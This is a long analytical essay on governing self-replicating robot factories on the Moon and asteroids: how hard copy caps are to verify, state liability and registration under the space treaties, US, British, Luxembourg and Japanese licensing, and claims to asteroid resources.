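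Proving that failures are rare enough is difficult. To be 95% confident that the chance of failure per copy is below one in 100 million, a tester would need about 300 million copies in a row without a failure. No one could build that many factories as a test. A laboratory rig that copied only the memory, once a second, would take nine and a half years. It would also be testing memory made on Earth, while the factories on the Moon would use memory that other copies had made from lunar soil.

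After launch, she would have to rely largely on reports from the machines and their operator. A satellite could count factories more than 100 metres across, but the count would reveal a broken cap only after the number of factories exceeded it. A low cap would therefore be easier to enforce than a high one. With a cap of 1,024, the 1,025th factory would be evidence of a failure, while the same failure under a cap of a million could go unnoticed for another decade.

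A physical counter protects well against accidents but much less well against the operator, who could remove the cap on purpose. A system that can make magnetic memory can make a longer tail, so the operator would only have to send up the instructions, which would do what telomerase does in a tumour.

### Leaving the limit out

An operator has some reason to want a limit, since machines outside its control endanger its business too. A high cap also wouldn't restrict copying in the early years. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* suggests that operators might switch replicators to other work once there were enough of them. A cap set above the planned number would then never interfere with the operator's plans.

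The checks slow growth more than the cap does because they take time in every round of copying. If inspecting and correcting each copy lengthens the doubling time by 10%, the lunar company has about 545 machines after ten years instead of 1,024, and about 297,000 after 20 years instead of just over a million. An operator racing a rival for the best ground would be tempted to skip the checks and to set the cap so high that it hardly limited growth.

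Jacobstein warned that very strict rules on nanotechnology would put the countries that obeyed them at a disadvantage, and that a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it. The guidelines therefore proposed cheaper insurance for companies that complied and less access to technology and markets for those that did not. These incentives could work on a company that needs insurers and customers, but a government running its own lunar programme may need neither.

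## Who answers for a robot built on the Moon

In the lunar company's fifth year of operation, one of its digging robots runs into a Japanese rover and wrecks it. The robot is a third-generation copy made entirely from lunar soil. Nobody at the company ordered its construction, and it chose its own route. Japan asks the United States to pay for the rover.

Both countries have joined the three treaties that matter most here: the Outer Space Treaty (*Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*), the Liability Convention (*Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*, 1972), and the Registration Convention (*Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space*). Many of the duties in these treaties begin with a launch, but this robot was built on the Moon and never launched.

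### Responsibility for the company's activities

Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, States bear responsibility for "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. This responsibility comes from the activity, so it doesn't depend on what the robot is made of. The treaty does not define "national activities". Pedrazzi (2008), in *Outer Space, Liability for Damage*, thinks the term probably covers both what a State's own companies do and what anyone does from its territory. Both descriptions fit the lunar company, which is American and operates from US territory.

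Lawyers disagree about how far this responsibility goes. On the prevailing view, a company's acts in space count automatically as acts of its State. This was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to ban private space activity, and the United States, which wanted companies to be free to operate. On a minority view, which Pedrazzi himself has defended, the State only has to authorise and supervise its companies properly, and can escape responsibility for what was beyond its control. Which view applies could decide Japan's case, because a government has very little control over a robot when nobody ordered it or chose its route.

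Even on the prevailing view, Japan would have to show more than that its rover was wrecked, because responsibility in international law normally follows from breaking a rule, and an accident doesn't always break one. Japan could rely on Article IX, which requires States to act with "due regard" to one another's interests and to consult before an activity that might cause harmful interference. If Japan succeeded, the United States might have to restrain the machines as well as pay compensation, because a State has to end a continuing breach. However, Li (2025) points out in *Autonomizing Outer Space* that the treaty has no procedure for filing such a claim or calculating compensation.

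### Liability for launched objects

Article VII makes a State liable, even if it has broken no rule, when it launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. The liability covers damage by "such object or its component parts", including damage on the Moon. The seed factory was launched from Florida, so the United States is a launching State for it.

The Liability Convention adds two standards. A launching State is absolutely liable for damage on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight, so the victim does not have to prove fault. For damage to another State's space object anywhere else, the launching State is liable only if the damage was its own fault or that of "persons for whom it is responsible", so Japan has to prove fault.

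Japan would make its claim through diplomatic channels, normally within a year. If a year of negotiation then failed to settle it, either side could ask for a three-member Claims Commission, but the commission's decision would be binding only if both sides had agreed to that. Pedrazzi found that no such commission had ever met, and Li describes only one application of the convention, which followed the crash of the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 in January 1978. The satellite scattered radioactive fragments over northern Canada. Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars, and in April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay about half, without admitting liability under the convention. A system that doubled every year would have grown about ninefold in the 38 months between the crash and the settlement.

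The convention also covers only compensation. A commission could recommend payment for the rover, but the convention gives it no power to order the company to stop its robots or limit their number.

### Registration and control

Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the State of registry keeps "jurisdiction and control" over an object launched into space, so that State's law applies to the object. The Registration Convention requires a launching State to register a space object when it "is launched into earth orbit or beyond". The United States would register the seed factory, but it is unclear whether the duty would ever apply to a copy built on the Moon.

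The registration form doesn't suit the copies either. A State has to report an object's date and place of launch and its orbit, including the highest and lowest points, but a robot built in a lunar pit was never launched and has no orbit. States may add information about objects already on the register, so the United States could report the number of copies every year, but it would not have to.

Article VIII also provides that being in space does not change who owns "objects launched into outer space, including objects landed or constructed on a celestial body". This protects existing ownership but does not establish who first owns a robot made from lunar soil. That depends on who owns the soil.

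### Is the copy part of what left Florida?

The conventions define "space object" only as including its component parts, its launch vehicle and that vehicle's parts. Hobe (2007), in *Spacecraft, Satellites and Space Objects*, calls the term undefined but of key importance. Japan's liability claim depends on whether the term covers the robot.

Japan would argue that the robot is legally part of the seed factory. The reference to component parts is broad, and the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* explains that a launching State is still liable when a part, rather than the whole object, causes the damage. The ownership sentence in Article VIII also helps Japan because, read literally, it treats something constructed on the Moon as one kind of launched object. Hobe reads the treaty this way. Manfred Lachs, a judge at the International Court of Justice, took a similarly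 broad view. *Which Jurisdiction for Private In-space Assembled Autonomous Platforms?* (Rapp, Topka and Mallowan, 2021) quotes him as including objects that are "put together" after landing and "become a new entity".

These authorities are less helpful for a robot made from lunar soil. The words "constructed on a celestial body" appear in the sentence on ownership but not in Article VII, on liability. Lachs was describing things that had landed before someone assembled them, and Pedrazzi treats a fragment of a broken satellite as covered, but that fragment once travelled on a rocket. No part of this robot was ever launched or landed, and the robot was never attached to the seed factory.

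The United States could reply that the robot is a new object with no launching State. Rapp and colleagues accept that this follows from what they call a static reading of the treaties, because an object assembled in space is not launched. They prefer an evolutive reading, in which the meaning of the terms develops with the technology. They cite the International Court of Justice's judgment on the Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros dams, which treated a treaty between Hungary and Czechoslovakia as open to newer environmental rules. They also argue from the treaties' purposes of identifying objects and compensating victims. If objects made in space fell outside the treaties, they might count as *res nullius*, things that belong to no one. But Rapp and colleagues leave open the case of a platform built entirely from materials extracted in space, as the lunar robot is.

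Mineiro and Lal (2014), in *Legal Uncertainties Related to Additive Manufacturing in Space*, knew of no country that had registered a product made in space, so state practice does not settle who answers for one. They saw little difficulty with products that stay inside a registered facility, such as a spare part printed on a space station. The difficulties begin when a product leaves the facility and can cause damage by itself, both of which are normal for a self-replicating robot.

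In November 2019, experts in the Hague International Space Resources Governance Working Group adopted twenty "building blocks" for a future framework, including a provision on jurisdiction and control over products made in space, according to Universiteit Leiden's *Working Group hosted by IIASL adopts space resources provisions* (2019). An earlier version, the *draft building blocks*, defines a space object as one launched "from Earth" and a space product as one made in space "wholly or partially from space resources". Under these definitions, the robot would be a space product. This is clearer than stretching the term "component parts" to cover it, but the building blocks are not law, and a treaty that used these definitions would need a separate liability rule for products. Without one, the treaty would leave open the gap that Rapp and colleagues want to close.

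Closure also affects the argument, because if each copy contains chips from Earth, part of it did travel on a rocket. Rapp and colleagues suggest that the country that registered the delivery vehicle could claim jurisdiction over a platform built from its cargo. Japan's case would be even stronger if the imported chip had steered the robot into the rover. A company that reached full closure would therefore remove both the need for shipments and a legal connection to the United States.

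Japan could also avoid the question of the robot's status by blaming the seed factory, which is certainly a space object. As intended, the factory built a machine that built a machine that built the robot. Pedrazzi says the causal link has to be sufficiently direct. It would be fairly direct if the collision came from an error in the original software, which each generation copied unchanged. Japan would have a weaker case if the error first appeared in the second generation.

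The United States might not want its argument about new objects to succeed. Article III of the Liability Convention protects only space objects and the people and property on board them. If copies are not space objects, the United States could not claim under it when a Japanese rover damaged one of the company's robots. The country with the most machines on the Moon would have the most unprotected property, so it has a good reason to accept the broader reading, under which copies are space objects. That reading also fits the convention's aim of compensating victims. A commission would probably prefer it, but no commission has had to decide the question.

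### Fault when the robot chose the route

Even if Japan wins the argument about the robot's status, it must prove fault, which the Liability Convention does not define. According to Li, the negotiators deliberately left out a standard of care because they expected few accidents in space and did not want to delay the treaty. Pedrazzi thinks the lack of clear standards makes fault hard to establish even for ordinary collisions in orbit.

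The robot cannot be at fault, since the convention refers only to States and persons. Japan therefore has to find a human mistake, which Li expects to be difficult. A system that learns from its surroundings may make choices that its developers cannot predict or explain. If one AI system analyses the terrain and another drives, it may be unclear which went wrong. The launching State could then argue that it breached no duty of care.

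This defence is probably weaker than Li suggests. A company that lets its robots choose their own routes has still decided to do so, and Japan could look for carelessness in that decision and others. For example:

- The company knew where the rover was but did not keep its robots away.
- It never tested how the robots react to a moving obstacle.
- It skipped inspections of new copies to shorten the doubling time.
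- It had no way to stop a single robot.
- US officials approved the launch without asking about any of this.

Fault would be much easier to prove in a second accident. The copies inherit the same software, so after one collision the company would know that any of them could cause another. If it leaves the software unchanged and another robot wrecks another rover, the company is at fault for ordinary negligence.

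Japan would need evidence, and Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty might help it get some. The article opens equipment and installations on the Moon to representatives of other States, on a basis of reciprocity and with reasonable notice. It seems to cover copies because, unlike the rules on liability and registration, it does not mention launching. But the most useful evidence is likely to be the company's test results and software records on Earth, which the article does not cover.

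### Proposals for reform

Li would change the Liability Convention in three ways:

- "Launching State" would also cover States that procure or control the AI running a space object, and even private companies.
- For accidents on Earth, launching States would be absolutely liable only if the AI lacked proper certification. Otherwise the victim would have to show a breach of the standard of care. Li would keep the present rule until certification standards exist.
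- The standard of care would depend on the AI's level of autonomy, and would be stricter for systems that people can barely override.

The wider definition would help Japan if the robot's software came from a country that had no part in the launch. That definition would not settle the robot's status, because it still refers to AI that runs a space object. The standards of care would be more useful, since they would give Japan a definite benchmark for the company's conduct.

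The change to absolute liability is harder to defend. Li argues that States have less control over autonomous systems than over older spacecraft, and that victims can now find out more about accidents. But if even the developers cannot explain a machine's choice, a victim on the ground has an even greater need for a rule that does not require an explanation. Ioana Bratu, Arno Lodder and Tina van der Linden (2021), whom Li quotes, see no particular difficulty in holding States absolutely liable for autonomous objects. Certification would also be less reliable for copies, because their software might contain copying errors and would run on hardware that no official had tested.

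Rapp and colleagues would start by having governments reconsider the definitions of "space object", "launching" and "launching State". They also recommend that national laws require companies to register what they assemble in space. They mention a 2019 American bill that defined a space object to include any human-made object manufactured or assembled in outer space. The bill had not become law when they wrote, and its wording might have left room for dispute over whether a robot built by robots is human-made.

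Any amendment to the Liability Convention would bind only the States that accepted it, so a country with a fast-growing robot system could refuse to accept one. A UN working group is discussing recommended principles for space resources and hopes for consensus by 2027, according to the United Nations' *Outer Space* (2026), a record of its legal subcommittee's session. These principles would not amend the convention, but they could influence how States interpret it.

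### A satellite launched from the Moon

The law becomes clearer if the company's robots also build satellites and an electromagnetic launcher like the one Musk described sends them into Earth orbit. The United States has registered objects released from the International Space Station, and Mineiro and Lal think such a release can count as a launch from a facility. The lunar site could be a facility in the same sense. Rapp and colleagues add that the US legal definition of "launch" covers placing a payload in space, not just departures from Earth.

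The site is private and on no country's territory, which raises a problem lawyers have already discussed for rockets launched from the high seas. Some think the Liability Convention, read literally, does not cover such launches by private companies. According to Pedrazzi, the prevailing view is that Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes the company's launch an act of its State, which then counts as the launching State.

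If a satellite built on the Moon fell on a warehouse in Osaka, the United States would probably be absolutely liable, but the robot that built the satellite might have no launching State. Under the Hague group's draft definition, neither the satellite nor the robot would be a space object, because neither came from Earth.

### Selling the machines or going bankrupt

Suppose that the company sells the whole operation to a firm in Luxembourg. The United States remains a launching State for the seed factory, because a sale cannot change who launched it. Luxembourg cannot take over the registration, since the Registration Convention allows only a launching State to be the State of registry. Rapp and colleagues list several other grounds for jurisdiction over objects assembled in space. Before the sale nearly all of them lead to the United States, but afterwards they diverge:

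| Basis for jurisdiction over a copy | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of the factory that built it | United States for first-generation copies, unclear for later ones | The same |
| Registration of the vehicle that delivered imported parts | United States | United States for parts already delivered |
| Authorisation of the operation | United States | United States, Luxembourg or both |
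| Company's place of incorporation or main office | United States | Luxembourg |
| Nationality of the owner | United States | Luxembourg |

The sale could also defeat Japan's claim. If the new owner, a Luxembourg firm, carelessly lets a robot hit a rover, Luxembourg is responsible for the people at fault but is not a launching State. The United States, which is a launching State, may no longer be responsible for them. Japan could answer that registration itself makes a State responsible for the object, which Pedrazzi considers the most convincing interpretation. That interpretation would cover the seed factory, but it would cover the copies only if they counted as part of the factory.

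Mineiro and Lal ask whether transferring a product should end the launching State's liability, and find no clear answer. The sale of an ordinary satellite involves one existing machine, but if a system doubles every year, half its machines will have been built after the sale by the end of the first year, and seven-eighths by the end of the third. If all of them count as part of the seed factory, the United States is liable for a growing population of machines that belongs to a foreign firm. According to Rapp and colleagues, France deals with part of this problem by requiring French buyers to get official authorisation before they acquire an object already in space.

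Bankruptcy leaves the robots without an operator, but they may keep working. The Liability Convention makes the State pay, not the company, so Japan's claim over the seed factory does not depend on how much money the company has left. Hobe notes that the treaties do not prohibit States from abandoning their space objects, but abandonment does not cancel liability for the launch.

The copies are more of a problem because, once the company no longer exists, it is doubtful whether a robot working by itself is any country's "national activity". A copy has no registration, and it may have no owner either if the liquidator gives up the company's rights. Japan's best argument on fault would then be that the United States failed to supervise the company while it existed, for example by not requiring a way to shut the machines down.

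### Settled and arguable outcomes

Some of the answers are clear. The United States cannot avoid liability for the seed factory by arguing that a private company owned it. If the wrecked rover had belonged to another American company, that company would have no claim under the Liability Convention, which excludes damage to the launching State's own nationals, and would have to sue in an American court.

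| What happens on the Moon or on Earth | Position of the United States | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| The seed factory wrecks the Japanese rover | Liable if there was fault | Settled |
| The company's activities break a treaty rule | Responsible under Article VI | Settled on the prevailing view |
| A copy with imported chips wrecks the rover | Liable if there was fault | Arguable, but likely |
| A copy made entirely of lunar material wrecks the rover | Liable if there was fault | Arguable |
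| The wrecked rover was itself built on the Moon | Liable for fault only if Moon-built machines are space objects | Arguable |
| Dust from digging covers the rover's solar panels | Liable for fault only if "damage" covers more than a direct impact | Arguable |
| A lunar-built satellite falls on Japan | Absolutely liable | Arguable, but likely |

The United States could settle several of the arguable cases without a new treaty by registering the copies as its space objects. Each State decides what its register contains, so one entry could cover all of them, with a new total every year. Other countries would then know whom to ask for payment, and the company's machines would have a better claim to protection. But the United States would be accepting liability for thousands of robots its officials had never seen, and would have little reason to do so unless it had set strict conditions before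 the launch.

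## Licensing the first machine under national law

The lunar company must satisfy American law before it can launch its seed factory from Florida. The United States has no statute for self-replicating robots or for lunar factories of any kind. It requires a launch licence and a radio licence, and in 2026 it began developing a voluntary certificate for activities that neither licence covers.

### The duty to authorise and supervise

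Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes States responsible for what their companies do in space and requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of those companies by "the appropriate State Party". It does not define the appropriate State or explain what supervision involves. For the lunar company, the appropriate State is clearly the United States, since its headquarters and launch site are there.

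Lawyers disagree about what Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires. Laura Montgomery, a former government space lawyer, told a House subcommittee in 2017 that the article does not bind companies directly and leaves Congress free to decide which activities need a licence. Her view has some support in practice, because no government licenses everything an astronaut does in orbit. The more common reading is that every private mission needs some form of permission, which creates a problem for the United States whenever a company plans something that no agency has the power to approve.

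Supervision is even less settled. A government can supervise an ordinary satellite mostly by keeping a file on it, but a file on the seed factory would soon cover only one of the lunar company's many machines. A yearly letter from the company would still be enough under a weak reading of Article VI. Under a stronger reading, the government would have to be able to intervene, because supervision means more than watching. The word "continuing" slightly favours the stronger reading, because it would add little if approval at launch were sufficient. But the article specifies no particular powers, and in practice governments have supervised lightly.

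### The launch licence

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and re-entries. Licensing includes a payload review, in which the FAA and other agencies check whether the cargo would endanger public safety, national security, foreign policy interests or the country's international obligations. The applicant has to describe the payload and what it will do in space.

This review gives officials broader grounds than any other compulsory federal review for asking how the seed factory copies itself. They could refuse approval on the ground that nobody would supervise the copies, which would arguably put the United States in breach of Article VI. A partial precedent is the FAA's 2016 approval of a small lunar lander from Moon Express, a Florida company that had volunteered extra information about its mission to help the government meet its treaty duties. The FAA limited that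 approval to the one mission.

The FAA has no authority over what the factory does after landing. It would not count the copies, and if the company broke a promise to stop at 1,024 machines, the FAA's main recourse would be to refuse later launches. That threat would be serious only while the factory still imported parts, because the FAA could then hold up a delivery until the company gave an explanation.

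In July 2026 the FAA also proposed narrowing its reviews of commercial space licences by waiving requirements under 13 environmental and natural-resource laws, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026). Those laws mainly protect land, water and wildlife on Earth, so waiving them would do little to reduce protection of the Moon, but it would remove an opportunity for the public to object before a launch.

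### The radio licence

The company also needs a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for its radios. The FCC rewrote its satellite rules in July 2026. *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (FCC, 2026) creates a category for spacecraft without a fixed orbit, including those on the Moon. According to Perry and Goel's *Ground Control to Major Reform* (2026), the agency still had to announce when the rules would take effect.

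The FCC defines a "space station" as radio equipment on an object that is beyond most of the Earth's atmosphere, has been there or is intended to go there. Unlike many treaty rules, this definition does not depend on a launch, so it covers the transmitter on a robot made entirely from lunar soil. The FCC may therefore have clearer authority over the copies than any other US agency, but only over their radios. It used "space station" rather than "spacecraft" in the new category's name to make that limit clear.

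Other parts of the rules are hard to apply to the copies. An applicant must describe any rovers aboard the spacecraft that will communicate with it on the lunar surface, but a robot built on the Moon was never aboard. Applicants in this category must also register with a tracking service at least 30 days before launch, as Perry and Goel explain, but a copy has no launch date.

One licence can cover a system of "one or more" stations. The definition sets no maximum, but the FCC could set one in the licence. In December 2022 it authorised 7,500 of the nearly 30,000 second-generation Starlink satellites that SpaceX had requested and put off a decision on the rest. A similar limit on lunar transmitters would need a reason within the FCC's remit, such as radio interference. It would also not limit the number of robots, because a hundred robots could share one transmitter through cables or laser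 links, and the FCC does not license lasers.

The new rules make a cap less likely. The FCC now presumes that an application complying with its rules is in the public interest. It lists seven situations that call for closer review, such as foreign ownership and requests for waivers, none of which concerns what the machine does. Most licences will last 20 years, long enough for the lunar company to have more than a million machines.

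The FCC requires every applicant to certify that its stations can be commanded to stop transmitting immediately. Using that command on a self-replicating system could make matters worse, because the robots may keep digging and copying themselves while their operator loses track of them. Cancelling the company's licence has the same drawback, since the company could no longer legally send a stop command.

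A recent case shows how narrowly the FCC reads its powers. In 2026 it approved Earendil-1, a demonstration satellite from the company Reflect Orbital that will reflect sunlight towards Earth. Objectors raised its effects on astronomy, wildlife and aviation. Morgan Lewis reports that the FCC considered concerns about the reflector outside its communications authority, and noted that the application was for a single satellite. *Reflect Orbital just got permission to launch its 1st space mirror* (Wall, 2026) reports that tens of thousands more could follow over ten years. Reflect Orbital will need new approvals and many more launches to reach that number, so officials will have other chances to refuse, whereas the seed factory's owner might be able to expand without either.

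Congress has shown little interest in giving the FCC a broader role. Before the July vote, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee asked the agency to postpone it and keep to radio licensing (*Chairman Babin, Ranking Member Lofgren Urge FCC to Postpone Vote*, 2026). The FCC has since narrowed its reviews further by voting to exempt satellite licensing from environmental review (SatNews, *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews*, 2026).

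### The missing licence for work on the Moon

Neither agency regulates mining, manufacturing or copying on the Moon. *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) recounts a decade of attempts to fill this gap. In 2015 Congress asked the Obama administration for a plan, and the administration chose the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. Republicans in Congress preferred the Department of Commerce, and a bill giving it this authority nearly passed in 2018. In 2023 the Biden administration sent its own proposal just as a House committee was about to take up a different bill, and the effort stalled again.

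An executive order of August 2025 told the Commerce Department to propose "individualized mission authorizations" for activities that existing rules do not clearly govern. The Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026) proposes a voluntary certificate for companies and lists lunar surface operations and mining among the activities that may need one.

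By December 2026 the scheme had reached a pilot phase. The office received nearly 40 applications, including some for the lunar surface, and chose four companies on 12 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *Space Commerce Office Picks 4 Firms for Certification Pilot* (2026). The office has also published a first application form for public comment, as its *Space Commerce Certification* announces. A pilot certificate has no direct legal effect, according to Mondaq's *Office Of Space Commerce Opens Pilot For Novel Space Mission Authorizations* (2026), and companies still need their other licences.

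The office's director, Taylor Jordan, told a House hearing in July that fully closing the gap might require powers the office lacks (Morgan Lewis, *OSC Moves Ahead with Certification Framework for Novel Commercial Space Missions*, 2026). Congress has still not granted them. Mondaq's *Cleared for Launch* suggests that Congress should perhaps specifically authorise even the voluntary scheme, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. The engineering society AIAA (2025) wanted one agency to have explicit authority over these activities, but with a presumption of approval and hard deadlines.

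### What the certificate would do about copies

Under the March proposal, one certificate can cover several objects if the company can anticipate their activities when it applies. The lunar company could probably describe its copies' design and how fast their number will grow. It would have more trouble describing where a tenth-generation robot will be working or when operations will end, which the application must also include.

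A certified company has to report any material change. If it has told the government that it will double its machines every year, reaching 1,024 machines is part of the certified plan and needs no report. If it applied for ten machines, adding an eleventh would probably be a material change. The number in the application would therefore serve as a soft cap, so officials should insist that every application include a number.

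They would find it harder to impose a lower number than the company wants. The Commerce Department must approve an application within 120 days, or 180 if agencies disagree, unless it finds one of a few listed grounds for denial. An agency that wants a condition has to show four things:

- The risk is "specific and compelling".
- The condition would be effective against it.
- The government cannot already deal with the risk in another way.
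- No less restrictive measure would work.

These tests make sense for a satellite repair mission, where agencies can draw on years of experience. A machine that nobody has built has no accident record, so an agency would have to rely on calculations, such as the chance that one copy in a million loses its copying limit. It would then have to persuade the Secretary of Commerce that those calculations are specific enough.

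After launch, the office plans to supervise through "light-touch" methods such as periodic statements from the company. It could revoke the certificate of a company that broke its commitments, but because the certificate is voluntary, revocation would not by itself make continued operation illegal. The proposal therefore suggests that other agencies build the certificate into their own licences. The FCC, for example, could waive its debris rules for a company on condition that it kept its certificate. If the company lost the certificate, the FCC could then take action, again through the radio licence.

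| | Reviews copying? | Counts or caps copies? | Powers after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA payload review | It could | No, but it could refuse the launch | Mainly over later launches |
| FCC radio licence | No | Only their transmitters | Can stop transmissions |
| Commerce certificate | Yes, if the company applies | Yes, if a cap passes the four tests | Can revoke the certificate |

### Britain, Luxembourg and Japan

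British law reaches further, because the Outer Space Act 1986 and the Space Industry Act 2018 require a licence for "any activity in outer space" as well as for launching or operating a space object. Whether a copy is legally a space object, the hardest question for Japan in its dispute over the wrecked rover, would therefore matter much less to a British regulator. The 1986 Act also treats people as carrying on an activity if they cause it or are responsible for its continuing, which describes a company whose robots copy themselves without being told to. If a company breaches its licence, the government can order it to stop the activity or dispose of the object.

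Luxembourg's 2017 space resources law lets companies own what they mine, but it also requires government authorisation for each mission. Ministers can set limits on the mission and specify how they will supervise it. The company must assess the risks and show that it can cover them financially. Operating without authorisation is punishable by up to five years in prison. The law does not mention machines that copy themselves, but the limits could easily include a maximum number of machines.

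Japan's Space Activities Act of 2016 is stricter, requiring a separate permit for each satellite controlled from a facility in Japan. The Act's definition of a satellite includes artificial objects placed on other celestial bodies. If robots built on the Moon count as "placed" there, a Japanese version of the lunar company would need 512 new permits in its tenth year. The company could try to avoid this requirement by arguing that it does not control a robot that chooses its own tasks, or by moving the control room abroad.

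All three governments could impose a cap under their existing powers, but they would have to enforce it through the company. An order from London, for example, would stop the robots only if they still obeyed the company.

### Moving to a more lenient country

If the lunar company reincorporates abroad because it dislikes its American conditions but still launches from Florida, the rocket needs an FAA licence and the FAA can review the payload, whoever owns it. A US company that launches from abroad also needs an FAA licence. To escape American law, the company would have to move its ownership, operations and launches abroad, and find a foreign rocket that can carry 100 tonnes of factory in a reasonable number of trips.

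Some companies may ignore a refusal. The FCC turned down an application from Swarm Technologies, a California start-up, because it feared that the company's tiny satellites would be too hard to track. Swarm launched four of them on an Indian rocket anyway in January 2018. After the FCC found out, the company agreed to pay $900,000. That was a lot of money for a start-up, but it would be a tiny fraction of a lunar factory's budget.

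Developers could seek a license in a country with lenient rules, much as shipowners register vessels in Panama or Liberia for low taxes and light regulation. Other countries protect themselves partly by inspecting foreign ships in their ports. Any country with a suitable rocket can similarly set conditions for the payloads it launches, both foreign and domestic. But a seed factory with full closure, meaning it can make all its own parts, needs only one launch, so the launching country has only one chance to impose conditions.

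A lenient host would be responsible for the company's activities under Article VI and might be liable for damage if it counted as a launching State. These risks may not deter it much, because liability for damage on the Moon depends on fault, which is hard to prove, while the jobs and tax revenue would arrive immediately.

The company may not need to move, however, because the United States does not require a licence for lunar manufacturing once the factory has landed. A British firm would gain more by moving to Florida than an American firm would by moving to London, although the 1986 Act would still apply to any British nationals who ran the operation from Florida.

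### Conditions that officials could set now

Reporting is the easiest condition to impose. The FCC already makes operators share location data, and the Commerce certificate allows for regular reports. Reports should be due when the number of machines reaches set levels rather than on fixed dates. If the company reported each time its total doubled, 20 reports would cover the growth from one machine to a million, and they would come more often if the robots copied themselves faster than planned.

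British or Luxembourg officials could write a staged limit on the number of machines into a licence, and in the United States the company could commit to one in its payload review or certificate. Suppose the first stage allows 64 machines, which takes six years to reach. If the company applied for the next stage when it had about 51 machines, a 120-day review would end just as it reached 64, so the work would not have to stop. Officials would by then have six years of evidence about how often copies fail. They would have much less time to gather evidence at later stages if each one allowed only a single doubling.

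Existing powers also allow for a shutdown test before launch. British licences can permit officials to inspect and test equipment, and the FAA could ask for test results when it judges whether the payload is safe.

US insurance rules help least. The FAA requires a launch company to show that it can pay for the maximum probable loss from the licensed launch, up to $500 million for third-party claims. This does not cover a collision on the Moon five years later. Britain and Luxembourg can require insurance for the mission itself. An insurer that set a new premium each year based on the number of machines would have its own reasons to count them and demand inspections.

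The most effective condition would combine the radio licence with broadcast control from Earth. The FCC could then stop the copying by withdrawing the licence, which would otherwise leave the copying unsupervised. It could not easily demand this design itself, but the FAA could consider it in the payload review, where a company might offer it to win approval. Investors would probably object, because a government that could stop the copying for safety reasons could also threaten to do so in a tax or trade dispute.

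## Claims to resources by a growing asteroid mine

Suppose the lunar company sends a second seed factory to an asteroid one kilometre across, where nobody has worked before. Like NASA's 1980 design, the factory weighs 100 tonnes and forms a disc 120 metres wide. The number of factories doubles every year. Each copy takes 4,500 tonnes of rock, based on the NASA team's figure of 45 kilograms of rock per kilogram of machinery at full closure. The asteroid has about 3.1 square kilometres of surface and contains roughly a billion tonnes of rock.

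| Years since copying began | Factories | Share of the surface covered | Share of the rock processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1% | 0.002% |
| 5 | 32 | 12% | 0.01% |
| 8 | 256 | 92% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1,024 | All of it | 0.4% |
| 16 | 65,536 | All of it | 28% |
| 17 | 131,072 | All of it | 56% |

The surface fills up in the ninth year, so later copies would have to tunnel inwards or float alongside. If they could keep doubling that way, they would use up the rock in the eighteenth year. The 45-kilogram figure is for lunar soil and could be badly wrong for an asteroid, but even a tenfold error would move that date by only three or four years.

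A Japanese expedition might choose the same asteroid in the fifth year, when most of the surface was still free. If its lander took four years to build and fly, it would have nowhere left to land.

Whether a company may lawfully take an asteroid depends on what "taking" means. Legal title would make someone the owner of the ground, even where they had no machines. Lawful extraction lets a miner keep what it digs out. Physical occupation is only the fact that a machine is on a spot, so nobody else can use it.

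### Free use, non-appropriation and due regard

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty makes celestial bodies "free for exploration and use by all States" on a basis of equality, with free access to all areas. The company can therefore start digging without any other country's consent, and the Japanese expedition can land without anyone's. Article I also requires exploration and use to benefit all countries, but it sets no shares, quotas or payments. Japan could argue that a mine which uses up a whole asteroid leaves nothing for others to use freely. The United States could reply that there are plenty of other asteroids, though that reply would be much weaker in a dispute over lunar ice.

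Article II of the Outer Space Treaty prohibits "national appropriation" of a celestial body by a claim of sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation", or by any other means. The prohibition also covers private companies, because their States are responsible for their activities under Article VI, as Chatzipanagiotis points out in *3D Printing Using Material from Celestial Bodies*.

The phrase "use or occupation" in Article II can be read in two ways. Under the narrower reading, the article only prevents occupation from creating title, so the company could cover the whole asteroid with factories and still own none of the ground. Under the wider reading, a State breaches the article if its companies permanently exclude everyone else, even if nobody claims ownership. The mine's growth would probably put the State in breach of the wider reading eventually, but it is hard to say in which year.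 The treaty sets no threshold between four factories, which are plainly just using the asteroid, and a thousand that leave nowhere to land, which look a lot like appropriation.

The duties of due regard and consultation in Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty are harder to apply to a mine that starts on an asteroid nobody else is using. A State must consult before starting a planned activity only if it has reason to believe that the activity could harmfully interfere with those of other States, though other States can also request consultations. When the United States launches a seed factory to such an asteroid, there are no other activities to interfere with. If Japan later makes plans for the asteroid, the United States can say that the mining started years ago. Japan's best answer is that each doubling of the mine is a new activity. That fits the purpose of the article but stretches its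 wording, because nobody plans each doubling separately.

Consultations don't have to end in agreement. Harvard research fellow Ely Sandler says in the Harvard Gazette's *Updating Cold War-era Outer Space Treaty long overdue* (2026) that nobody ever defined "due regard".

### Laws that let companies keep what they mine

Several countries have passed laws on extraction that leave the ownership of territory alone:

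- **United States (2015).** The Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act lets American citizens and companies own, use and sell the space resources they obtain. It also denies that this gives the United States sovereignty over any celestial body, as Hindustan Times' *No country owns the Moon* explains.
- **Luxembourg (2017).** The law states that space resources can be owned.
- **United Arab Emirates (2019).** The national space law provides for permits to exploit and trade in space resources.
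- **Japan (2021).** A licensed company owns what it mines in accordance with an approved plan, which has to state the place, period and method.

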